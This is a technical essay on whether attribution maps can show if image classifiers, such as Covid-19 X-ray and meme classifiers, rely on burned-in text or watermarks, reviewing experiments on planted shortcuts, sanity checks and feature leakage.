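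The team tested the markers by swapping them between an X-ray of a patient with Covid-19 and one of a patient without it. They measured the effect in log-odds, where a change of 1 multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. The positive image's score fell by 5.63, dividing its predicted odds of Covid-19 by nearly 280, and the negative image's score rose by 13.85, multiplying its odds by about a million.

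Any edit might change a network's output, so they also swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's score more. This control makes the result much more convincing, although the figures come from a single pair of X-rays.

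In a test using the same approach, moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where they tended to be in the Covid-19 images, raised the score by 6.57. The networks therefore depended on shoulder position as well as lettering, and an auditor who stopped after the marker swap would have missed part of the problem.

The team also trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and vice versa. It often added or removed markers and annotations, but it also changed the borders and opacity of the lungs. The classifiers' predictions reliably changed on the altered images. Because many features changed at once, this test can't isolate the effect of the lettering the way the marker swap does.

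The Spanish test has a similar limitation. The drop in performance shows that the networks had learned something specific to their training sources, but not that the markers caused the drop. A shortcut can even work at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over between their datasets, so a network could pass an outside test partly by using them.

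### Would an auditor find a tag that nobody mentioned?

An auditor who receives a finished model may not know which markings its training images had. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well attribution maps work in this situation. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate the maturity of a child's bones), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In some experiments they added the tag "MGH", styled like a hospital marker, to the training images of one class. In others they added a striped pattern or blurred the background.

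Before studying any maps, they checked which models depended on the planted shortcut. They took untagged images that a model had not assigned to the tagged class, pasted the tag onto them and counted how often the model switched to that class. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and every planted signal.

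They then made maps of tagged images with both kinds of model and compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. They measured similarity with SSIM, a standard score for how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, .2 to .4 is weak similarity, .5 to .7 is moderate and anything above .75 is high. Each cell of the table gives the figure for models that rely on the tag, followed by the figure for models that don't.

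| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | .65 / .56 | .51 / .42 | .71 / .76 |
| SmoothGrad | .66 / .53 | .49 / .48 | .76 / .73 |
| Integrated gradients | .67 / .46 | .47 / .41 | .79 / .77 |
| Guided backpropagation | .81 / .61 | .76 / .63 | .88 / .81 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, 50 of them in this study.)

The maps highlight the tag whether or not the model relies on it. Most of the gaps in similarity to the ideal map between the two kinds of model are modest, and for dogs the plain gradient produced maps closer to the ideal for the models that were *not* using the tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest similarity for the models that relied on the tag, but it was also the most prone to false alarms on both the X-rays and the dogs. The absolute values need some caution because the ideal map is blank almost everywhere and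 SSIM may reward any map that is mostly blank, but this doesn't make the two kinds of model easier to tell apart.

Adebayo and colleagues represent an unknown shortcut by giving the auditor only images without the tag. No map can highlight a missing tag, so the auditor would have to notice something odd about the rest of the map. To test this, they compared the two kinds of model's maps for untagged images. They conclude that an auditor would not detect the shortcut from the maps. For guided backpropagation on the hand X-rays, the similarity was .75, which supports their conclusion. For the other three methods it was only .35 to .39, so the maps did look different. But two separately trained networks may well produce different maps for reasons unrelated to a tag, and an auditor seldom has a sound model to compare with.

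An auditor who does not know about a tag may still have tagged images in the sample. If 20% of the images in a class have a tag, as in PASCAL VOC, a random sample of ten will include at least one tagged image about 89% of the time. If only 1% have it, the chance is about 10%. The discovery of the horse tag is therefore compatible with the negative result. The team's images included tagged horses, and the maps explained the score for "horse", the class that the tag predicted. Adebayo and colleagues recommend these two conditions for confirming a suspected shortcut.

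Software could in principle suggest candidates, so that nobody has to think of watermarks in advance. Adebayo and colleagues tried this with ACE, which cuts images into segments and tests how each type of segment affects the model. The segmentation isolated the planted tag in only 25% of the images they examined and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective. But even if a faulty model's explanations differ measurably from a sound one's, a person still has to notice the difference and recognise its cause.

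An auditor checking whether a classifier relies on the text in an image already suspects a specific shortcut, so the false alarms are a bigger concern for that audit than the results on unknown shortcuts.

### How well people do with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told only a randomly chosen subset of them about possible planted shortcuts.

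One group of participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Another saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "hospital tag". A third group saw the training images with the most influence on a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were as follows:

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
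|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People with maps rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, whether or not they had received a warning. Among those without a warning, the paper marks the result for the faulty model as statistically significant. But people with maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was undecided about a model that should have been rejected. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV results gave it a median below 3. TCAV tests a concept directly, so these participants had something close to an answer about whether the model used the tag, while people with maps had to infer this from highlighted pixels.

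The ratings are a fairly crude measure, because a 3 could come from someone who noticed the shortcut and thought it minor, or from someone who found the maps confusing. The control group rated the faulty model higher than the sound one after a warning, which suggests the ratings are fairly noisy. Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, so experienced auditors might do better.

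Earlier experiments, which Adebayo and colleagues summarise, also had discouraging results. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images. In a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. The difficulty may extend beyond images and maps. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), people who were shown the coefficients of a simple linear model of house prices still struggled to identify its mistakes.

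### What the confirmed cases have in common

Burned-in text is among the easier shortcuts for an attribution map to show, because it is usually visible and confined to one area. The horse tag, the X-ray markers and the zebra watermarks are all visible, and each takes up a small part of the image that a map can locate. When Adebayo and colleagues planted a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps for models that relied on the blur had a similarity of only .13 to .35 to the ideal map.

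In all three cases the researchers also compared the output with and without the lettering, or with different lettering. Other reports rely on the map alone. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a different neural network on PASCAL VOC and calculated a range of relevance scores for each pixel instead of a single score. The horse watermark stood out even at the 5th percentile, which the paper treats as confirmation that the network uses it. The highlighting is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one calculation, but the result doesn't show what the network would do without the watermark. The network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested, also trained on PASCAL VOC images, didn't need the watermark.

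In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps highlighted medically relevant regions as well as some undesirable ones. Finer maps from another gradient method also highlighted annotations on the X-rays, which the paper describes only as a possible shortcut.

An intervention can also show that a classifier depends on a feature less than suspected. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), a map of a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. The researchers identified the 20 filters in the network that were most relevant to the watermark and switched them off one after another. These filters helped the network recognise safes, but it could still do so without them. The map had correctly highlighted something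 the network used, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the network relied only on the watermark.

Adebayo and colleagues decided which of their own models were faulty by pasting the tag onto ordinary images and counting how often the label changed. They did this without maps, and an auditor who already suspects a particular piece of lettering can do the same.

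## If the text is highlighted, is the classifier using it?

The classifier isn't necessarily using highlighted text. The most direct evidence comes from *Feature salience*, in which Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe compared networks trained with a useful watermark, a useless one and none at all. The watermarks stood out in the attribution maps whether or not they had been informative.

### The watermark experiment

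The team started with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the informative version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark of a logo and some text near the top. In the uninformative version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, the team trained convolutional networks from five random starting points on five random splits of the data.

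They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, which is 0.5 for guessing. The networks trained on informative watermarks reached 0.92 on new images where the watermark was informative in the same way, but only 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs, so they had learned to use the watermark. The networks trained on uninformative watermarks scored about 0.89 on both sets of images.

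The team then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps for both. They took the absolute value of every score and calculated the relative importance of the watermark's pixels. They did the same with two "maps" that involve no network. One was the output of an edge filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours, and the other was the photograph, with brightness used as the importance score. The table gives the averages for cats with the watermark. Those for dogs were slightly lower.

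| Method | Informative watermark in training | Uninformative watermark in training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Brightness | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

On the copies without the watermark, the attribution methods gave the same pixels an average relative importance of 0.99 to 1.24. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method, while the difference between informative and uninformative training explained 2% to 3%. The results were similar when the watermark was in a random position instead of a fixed one.

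The highest figures come from the networks trained without watermarks. These networks can't have learned a shortcut from the watermark, but it did affect their output. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half of the images had the watermark, and to 0.85 when most dogs and few cats had it. The last figure suggests that the watermark lowered the score for "dog", so the highlighting had some basis for these networks. The comparison between informative and uninformative training is cleaner, because the networks trained on uninformative watermarks did about equally well whichever images had one.

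### Why lettering attracts attribution

One reason is that letters have many sharp edges. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, worked through a very small network that slides a single 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Let w be the filter's nine weights, and let a be 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 wherever it isn't. The gradient at a pixel is then

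∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ · wₖₘ

where k and m each run from −1 to 1. In an area of uniform colour, a has the same value everywhere, so all the pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, a is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and the gradient changes from pixel to pixel. The edges therefore show up in the map even if the weights are random.

Brightness is another reason, because of the factor xᵢ − bᵢ in integrated gradients. With a black baseline, white letters get the largest possible factor and black letters get zero. Suppose that letters cover 12% of an image, the picture has an average brightness of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its pixels are on average 0.2 away from mid-grey. Suppose also that the network is exactly as sensitive to the letters as to the picture. The factor alone then produces these values for the relative importance of the letters:

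| Baseline | White letters | Black letters |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.9 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 1.7 |
| Mid-grey | 2.1 | 2.1 |

An auditor could therefore find that a classifier emphasises a caption, or that it ignores the same caption, just by changing the baseline.

The watermark study tested whether edges or brightness values caused the highlighting. Image files normally store black as 0 and white as 1. The team reversed this, retrained the networks and computed the maps again. The photographs look the same, the networks did about as well as before, and the edge filter gives the same result because it measures only the size of the differences in brightness. But a baseline of zero now means white instead of black, so the highlighting should have disappeared if it came from brightness values and stayed if it came from edges.

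The outcome depended on the attribution method. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark area more importance when the watermark was present. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks, but showed no visible shift for the others.

The reversals are consistent with the methods' formulas. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP both contain the factor xᵢ − bᵢ, and LRP-ε is equivalent to input times gradient for a common type of network without additive constants, while deconvolution has no such factor. LRP-αβ is harder to explain, because it too assigns zero attribution to any pixel with a value of zero.

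Neither explanation applies directly to a caption that reaches the model as words, since it has no brightness or edges. The results are mainly a warning about text burned into the image.

### What the experiment leaves open

The team did not test a network that relied only on the watermark. Such a network would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the informative test images and 0.50 on images without watermarks. The team's networks reached 0.92 and 0.86, so they got most of their information from the animals. Maps might separate a network that uses only the watermark from one that doesn't use it at all more clearly than they separated these two groups.

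The figure of 2 to 3% also understates what the maps contain. It is a share of the variation across watermarked and clean images together, and adding the watermark causes most of that variation. But an auditor looks at images that have lettering. For watermarked images alone, the published averages and standard errors for integrated gradients imply that informative training explains about a tenth of the variation. If someone picked one watermarked cat at random from each group, the map from the informative group would have the higher relative importance about 69% of the time, assuming roughly normal distributions. That is better than tossing a coin, but it is still a poor basis for judging a single classifier. (The scores are averages over five networks, so the maps of individual networks would probably be less reliable.)

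A second experiment in the same study suggests that stronger reliance on a feature doesn't necessarily make that reliance easier to detect with attribution maps. The networks sorted animals from vehicles, and the team made the lightness of the whole image informative by darkening half of the animal images and lightening half of the vehicle images. When lightness stopped being informative, the AUROC of networks trained on these images fell from 0.97 to 0.64, a much larger drop than in the watermark experiment. Yet with every method except deconvolution, the importance of lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was, whichever data the network had been trained on. Lightness affects every pixel, though, so the result may not apply to lettering in one part of an image.

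Discarding the signs of the attribution scores may have hidden some of the difference between the networks. A network may respond a little to every edge of a useless watermark, producing small scores that could cancel if they kept their signs but add up when all are made positive. If the network treats the watermark as evidence for "dog", the signed scores should add up to a net contribution.

In Hinns and Martens's zebra experiment, the rank of the watermark did follow training. This may be partly because their method lets opposite scores within the watermark cancel and their networks covered a wider range of dependence on the watermark, up to complete dependence.

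The study did not include occlusion or Grad-CAM either. Occlusion might have done better, since it directly measures a change in the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) argues that occluding one feature at a time better explains each feature's role in isolation, while integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of several features. An auditor testing a watermark would therefore want to occlude the whole mark at once. Deconvolution was already a doubtful choice. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, criticises deconvolution because it can give a score of zero to a feature that changes the output.

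The watermark experiment tested only small convolutional networks of one design, with the attribution methods at their default settings. The results may differ for transformers or for carefully tuned methods, but an auditor would need evidence of that before relying on the maps.

### Networks with random weights

By 2018, researchers suspected that some attribution maps reflect the image rather than the model. That year, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output back towards the input, and recomputing the map after each step. A map that stays the same can't explain anything the network has learned.

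Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed the check because their maps did not change however many layers were random. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the outline remained recognisable after several blocks had become random, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately.

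The team also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks can only memorise their training images and do no better than guessing on new ones. Integrated gradients still produced maps in which a handwritten digit was clearly visible, and the team warned that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

Several later papers disputed what the check shows. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients in *A Note about*, a response to an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. They pointed out that about 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels get zero in every map, so any two maps of the same digit look highly correlated if one ignores the signs. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the maps of the trained and randomised networks fell to about 0.4. Multiplying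 the same image by two sets of random numbers gives almost the same correlation, 0.42, so the shared image was enough to account for what remained. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested an image classifier with randomised weights and found that leaving out the factor xᵢ − bᵢ roughly halved the similarity to the original map. They also trained BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Randomising its weights changed the maps completely, with or without the factor. This is somewhat reassuring about maps for captions that a model receives as words, but BERT received no images, so nothing competed with the text.

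Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. If a digit is the only thing in an image, a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one will both highlight it. They designed tasks in which the correct map depends on what the network has learned. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. Before training, the map highlighted both photographs. Afterwards it highlighted only the espresso, even with guided backpropagation, the method that had failed in 2018.

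Their result seems to contradict the watermark study, but the conditions were different. The espresso and the baboon were both ordinary photographs of the same size, so neither stood out much more than the other. The label also depended on only one of them, whereas in the watermark study the animal was useful for predicting the label too. The maps shown are individual examples, so they don't show how often the method is right.

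*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that the check favours noisy maps. A map made of random numbers passes easily, because two sets of random numbers are never alike. The paper also explains why a good map may change only a little. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to something, such as the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it either, so that area stays blank in the maps from before and after randomisation. By the same reasoning, lower layers that respond strongly to letters will pass a strong signal upwards whether or not the trained upper layers do anything useful with it.

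Binder and colleagues blurred the most highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better in these tests than the gradient methods that pass the check. They conclude that nobody should use the check on its own to rank methods, but they don't dispute that a map should depend on the model. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two modified versions of the check, one of which reduces the influence of noise. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists the check.

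### Lettering that the classifier cancels out

A network may also need a watermark's pixels to remove the watermark's effect. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It is not associated with the label, but it helps remove noise from another feature that is.

Take an image with two pixels. The first lies where the watermark covers the animal, and its value is s + w, where s is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and w is the strength of the watermark. The second lies beside the animal and contains only the watermark, so its value is w. If watermarks are equally common on dogs and cats, the second pixel on its own says nothing about the label. But the best classifier is

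f = x₁ − x₂ = (s + w) − w = s

which uses the second pixel to subtract the watermark from the first.

For a dog with w = 2, the pixels are 3 and 2, and input times gradient gives them scores of 3 and −2. The pixel that contains only watermark gets 40% of the absolute attribution. But removing the watermark from both pixels leaves the output at 1, so the output does not depend on the watermark, even though the classifier uses the pixels that contain it.

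Occlusion is also misleading here. Setting only the second pixel to zero raises the output from 1 to 3, because the classifier can no longer subtract the watermark from the first pixel. An auditor who blacks out part of the text could therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier depends on the text. To avoid this mistake, the auditor has to restore the picture underneath or compare the image with a copy that never had the watermark.

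*Feature salience* warns against "correcting" such a classifier, since that is unnecessary and could make it less accurate. Suppression probably wasn't the main cause of the highlighting in the watermark experiment, though. If it had been, the networks trained on uninformative watermarks should have emphasised the watermark more than the networks that had never seen one, but they emphasised it less.

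### A comparison model

These results imply that an auditor needs to know how much attribution the same lettering would get from a classifier that doesn't use it. To find out, the auditor makes a copy of the training data in which the lettering is unrelated to the label, for instance by putting the same watermarks on an equal share of every class, and trains a network of the same design on it. If the model receives captions as words, the auditor can shuffle the captions among the images instead.

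The comparison model's training images should include lettering. Suppose an auditor had computed integrated gradients for the networks in the watermark experiment. For cats, the figure for the networks that used the watermark was 1.89, which looks high next to the neutral value of 1. But it is only 0.17 above the 1.72 for networks trained on uninformative watermarks, and it is below the 2.44 for networks trained without watermarks. An auditor who used the networks trained without watermarks as the comparison would have wrongly concluded that the classifier did not use the watermark.

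The auditor also has to compute attributions for both models on the same class and test images, with the same method, baseline and treatment of signs. The auditor can then subtract one model's result from the other's for each image, which removes much of the variation that comes from the photographs. Training several comparison models from different starting points shows roughly how large a difference can arise by chance.

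Training the comparison model on images with unrelated lettering doesn't guarantee that it ignores lettering, so the auditor has to check by changing the lettering and measuring the scores. Adebayo and colleagues did something similar in 2022 when they selected their "normal" models. In their results, integrated gradients barely separated the two kinds of model on photographs of dogs, which shows that a comparison can be uninformative. It is therefore worth training another model to rely on the lettering. If an attribution method can't separate that model from the one that ignores the lettering, its map of the audited classifier is no evidence of whether the classifier relies on the lettering.

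The comparison is least reliable when the label depends heavily on the text. A meme classifier trained on shuffled captions may learn very little from the photographs, and its maps may differ from the audited classifier's only because it classifies badly. An auditor without access to the training data can't build a close comparison. Running an edge filter over the same images is an easy substitute, and for the cats in the watermark experiment it gave 1.79, close to the 1.72 that integrated gradients gave for the uninformative watermark. But the filter only measures how much the lettering stands out, and the agreement may not hold for other networks or methods.

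## If the picture is not highlighted, is the classifier ignoring it?

The classifier may still be using the picture, because a picture can decide the verdict and get no attribution. A classifier relies only on the text if the picture has no effect at all, so a map that misses an effect makes a false claim of exclusive reliance look true. A map can also give a lot of attribution to a picture that has no influence on the verdict, which makes a true claim look false.

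A picture can receive attribution and still be missing from the displayed map, because some software shows only the highest-scoring pixels. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives an example in which every pixel of object A scores 1, every pixel of object B scores 0.8, and the background scores 0.001. Object B has 24% of the total attribution, but it disappears if the software shows only as many of the top pixels as object A contains. An auditor should therefore check the attribution totals as well as the displayed map.

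### Small classifiers with known answers

The toy classifiers from the earlier sections show how a picture can lose its credit even when the totals are right. Let t = 1 if the caption contains a slur and v = 1 if the photograph contains a hate symbol, with a baseline of 0 for both. The meme being tested has both a slur and a symbol.

Shapley values split the credit evenly for the "either" and "both" classifiers, but the interaction term is −1 for "either" and +1 for "both". Occlusion also gives different results for the two, but it gives zeros for "either", just as it would for a broken classifier that always outputs 1.

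A "fallback" classifier uses the photograph only when there is no text. If a meme has a caption, the classifier relies only on the text and flags the meme if it contains a slur. If there is no caption, it flags a hate symbol in the photograph. Yet on the meme with a slur and a symbol, it gives the same outputs as the "either" classifier with both inputs, with either one alone and with neither. Occlusion, Shapley values and the interaction term therefore can't distinguish the two classifiers on that meme. The classifiers differ on a meme with a harmless caption and a hate symbol, which "either" flags and "fallback" doesn't.

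The last row of the table shows a sarcasm detector that flags a post if either the caption or the photograph is cheerful, but not both. In the post being tested, both are cheerful. Scores are listed for the text first, then the picture.

| Classifier and input | Output with neither | Text alone | Picture alone | Both inputs | Occlusion | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
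| "Either", slur and symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| "Both", slur and symbol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | +1 |
| "Fallback", slur and symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| "Fallback", harmless caption and symbol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 and 0 | −½ and ½ | −1 |
| Sarcasm detector, both cheerful | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | −2 |

A Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the picture. In the sarcasm detector, the picture gets a value of zero, although removing it reverses the verdict. Shapley values guarantee that an input with no effect gets zero, but an input that has an effect can get zero too. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) lists this guarantee among the standard axioms as "sensitivity".

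Writing out the Shapley value of the picture shows where the trouble comes from. With b as the baseline picture and ∅ as missing text,

φ_V = ½ [f(T, V) − f(T, b)] + ½ [f(∅, V) − f(∅, b)]

This is the average of the picture's effect with the caption and its effect without the caption. For the sarcasm detector, those effects are −1 and +1, so they cancel. For "either" they are 0 and 1, and for "both" they are 1 and 0.

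The formula also shows which of the three claims about reliance each score can support:

- **The picture did not matter for this image.** Occluding the whole picture tests this directly, but only for one replacement, the baseline.
- **It does not matter on average.** The auditor needs the average size of the occlusion effect over the dataset, with the signs removed first so that increases and decreases can't cancel.
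- **It could not matter even if the text were absent.** This needs the picture's effect without a caption, f(∅, V) − f(∅, b), for many pictures. Occluding the picture while the caption is present says nothing about it.

A Shapley value alone supports none of the three, since it mixes the picture's effect when the caption is present with its effect when the caption is absent. An auditor who also has the interaction term can separate the two effects. Adding half the interaction to φ_V gives the effect with the caption, and subtracting half gives the effect without it.

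So far the picture has counted as a single input, but most maps score small patches. Even occlusion can then miss a picture that affects the output. Suppose a classifier outputs "hateful" only when the caption contains a slur and the photograph contains at least one hate symbol, and this photograph has two symbols in different patches. Covering either patch leaves the other symbol visible, so both patches score 0 while the slur scores 1, giving a text share of 100%. But deleting the whole photograph changes the output to "not hateful". Shapley values do a little better, giving the slur ⅔ and each patch ⅙, but the resulting text share of 67% still doesn't show that the "hateful" output depends on the photograph being there.

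A black baseline can also hide parts of a picture, because integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to black areas of a photograph for the same reason that it assigns zero to black letters.

These examples concern whether the picture has any effect, which is harder to establish than which input has more effect. Hasić and colleagues paired pictures of a coloured digit with text records containing an unrelated number. They trained one classifier to predict the number in the text and another to name the digit in the picture. Their method, which keeps the interaction between the inputs separate, identified the right input as dominant in every case they tested. This is good evidence that the method can find the dominant input, but the picture can still change some verdicts when the text dominates.

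### A highlighted pattern that carries no information

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, studied the opposite error. To test whether the pixels with the largest gradients matter most for a prediction, they built a dataset in which they knew which pixels mattered.

The dataset, BlockMNIST, uses handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains the same pattern in every image, a square with lines through it.

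The team trained a ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, and a simpler network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Both classified 99.99% of new images correctly. Setting the pixels in the pattern's block to zero left almost all the predictions unchanged. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both the pattern and the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps were showing where a digit could have been. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the other half, so the network has to respond to digits in both places. They call this feature leakage, because features that matter in other images leak into the map of the image being explained. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradients of networks trained on that version highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern. The results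 were the same with other pairs of digits and with all ten. They also ruled out the networks' random starting weights as the cause, since the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them.

A simple example shows how leakage can arise. Suppose an image has ten positions, and one of the first five contains +1 or −1, depending on the class. All the others contain 0. The classifier

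f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

is always right, and its gradient is 1 at each of the five positions wherever the signal happens to be. This classifier is linear, so it couldn't do otherwise. But Shah and colleagues prove that leakage also occurs in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, which could in principle highlight only the position with the signal. For their simplified data, there is a classifier with the largest possible safety margin whose gradient has the same size at all the positions where a signal can occur and is zero everywhere else. When they trained real networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-position data, the gradients had this pattern.

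Memes have a similar structure, because their captions can be at the top, the bottom or both. A classifier that has learned to respond to lettering in either place might have large gradients at the bottom of a meme whose only caption is at the top. An auditor would see a highlighted part of the photograph and could wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the picture.

In the ten-position example, input times gradient would solve the problem because the empty positions are zero. It is less clear what would help with real images. Shah and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion on BlockMNIST. All five highlighted the pattern, but none highlighted it when the digit was always at the top.

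The occlusion result makes it doubtful that the networks ignored the pattern. Occlusion highlights the pattern only if covering it changed the score. Shah and colleagues infer from the accuracy and the unchanged predictions that the networks used only the digit, but a score can change without changing the predicted label. The equation for exclusive reliance is about scores, so by that standard the networks may have used the pattern a little.

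*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) takes this view. It defines feature leakage as a classifier's actual reliance on uninformative artefacts and treats it as a fault in the network that needs repair. The repair method changes the weights of one layer so that an image with the artefact produces the same internal activity as a clean copy. The paper reports that a single clean example can be enough. If this view is right, at least some of the highlighting in BlockMNIST correctly showed what affected the score, and the mistake was to treat it as evidence about the label.

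Training can also reduce leakage. Shah and colleagues trained some networks adversarially, including images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. These networks' gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Real images are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and an ordinary network may be sensitive to changes that would never occur in a real image, which adds clutter to its gradient. They prove that if a network is insensitive to very small unrealistic changes, its gradient follows realistic ones. They also prove that an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probability of each class, has nonzero gradients only on the parts of an image that help to tell the classes apart.

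Their account also has limits. In some tasks the image doesn't divide cleanly into useful and useless parts, for instance when almost any background gives some hint about the class. Excessive robustness also affects accuracy as well as the gradients. The bigger problem for an auditor is that retraining a classifier to be robust produces a different classifier, whose map may be cleaner but doesn't show what the original was doing.

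Shah and colleagues also ran a test on ordinary photographs that is relevant to pictures with little attribution. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient, kept a fixed percentage from the top, set the rest to zero and trained a new network on the resulting images. They did the same with pixels from the bottom of the ranking and compared the accuracies. If large gradients marked the useful pixels, the network trained on the top pixels should have been more accurate.

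On two sets of photographs, ResNets trained on the *bottom* pixels did better than those trained on the top pixels whenever the team kept less than about 40% of the pixels. When the team kept 20%, the bottom pixels were ahead by about 5 percentage points for one of three other designs, and the top pixels were ahead by 1 or 2 points for the other two. With adversarially trained versions, the top pixels were ahead by roughly 15 points.

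This test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. But it shows that a region with small gradients can contain plenty of information about the class. A caption that stands out in a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the photograph contains no information about the class.

### Letters and boxes

Kim and colleagues tested attribution methods on images with lettering, and one of their networks relied only on the letter. Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The possible combinations make 12 groups of images.

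The team wrote seven rules for labelling the images and trained a separate network on each. In the two "simple" rules, the label depends on a single object, either the letter or the presence of the large box. A third rule gives a positive label only if both boxes are present. In the other four, one object determines which of the remaining objects counts. On new images, each network was at least 90% accurate in every group that its rule covered. Because the groups differ by single objects, this is good evidence that the networks followed the rules.

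The score for a map is the share of all attribution that falls on the relevant objects. For the network that uses only the letter, this is the text share. Kim and colleagues count a share above 0.5 as a success. They count it as a failure if the irrelevant objects get more than the relevant ones. (Attribution on the background counts for neither.)

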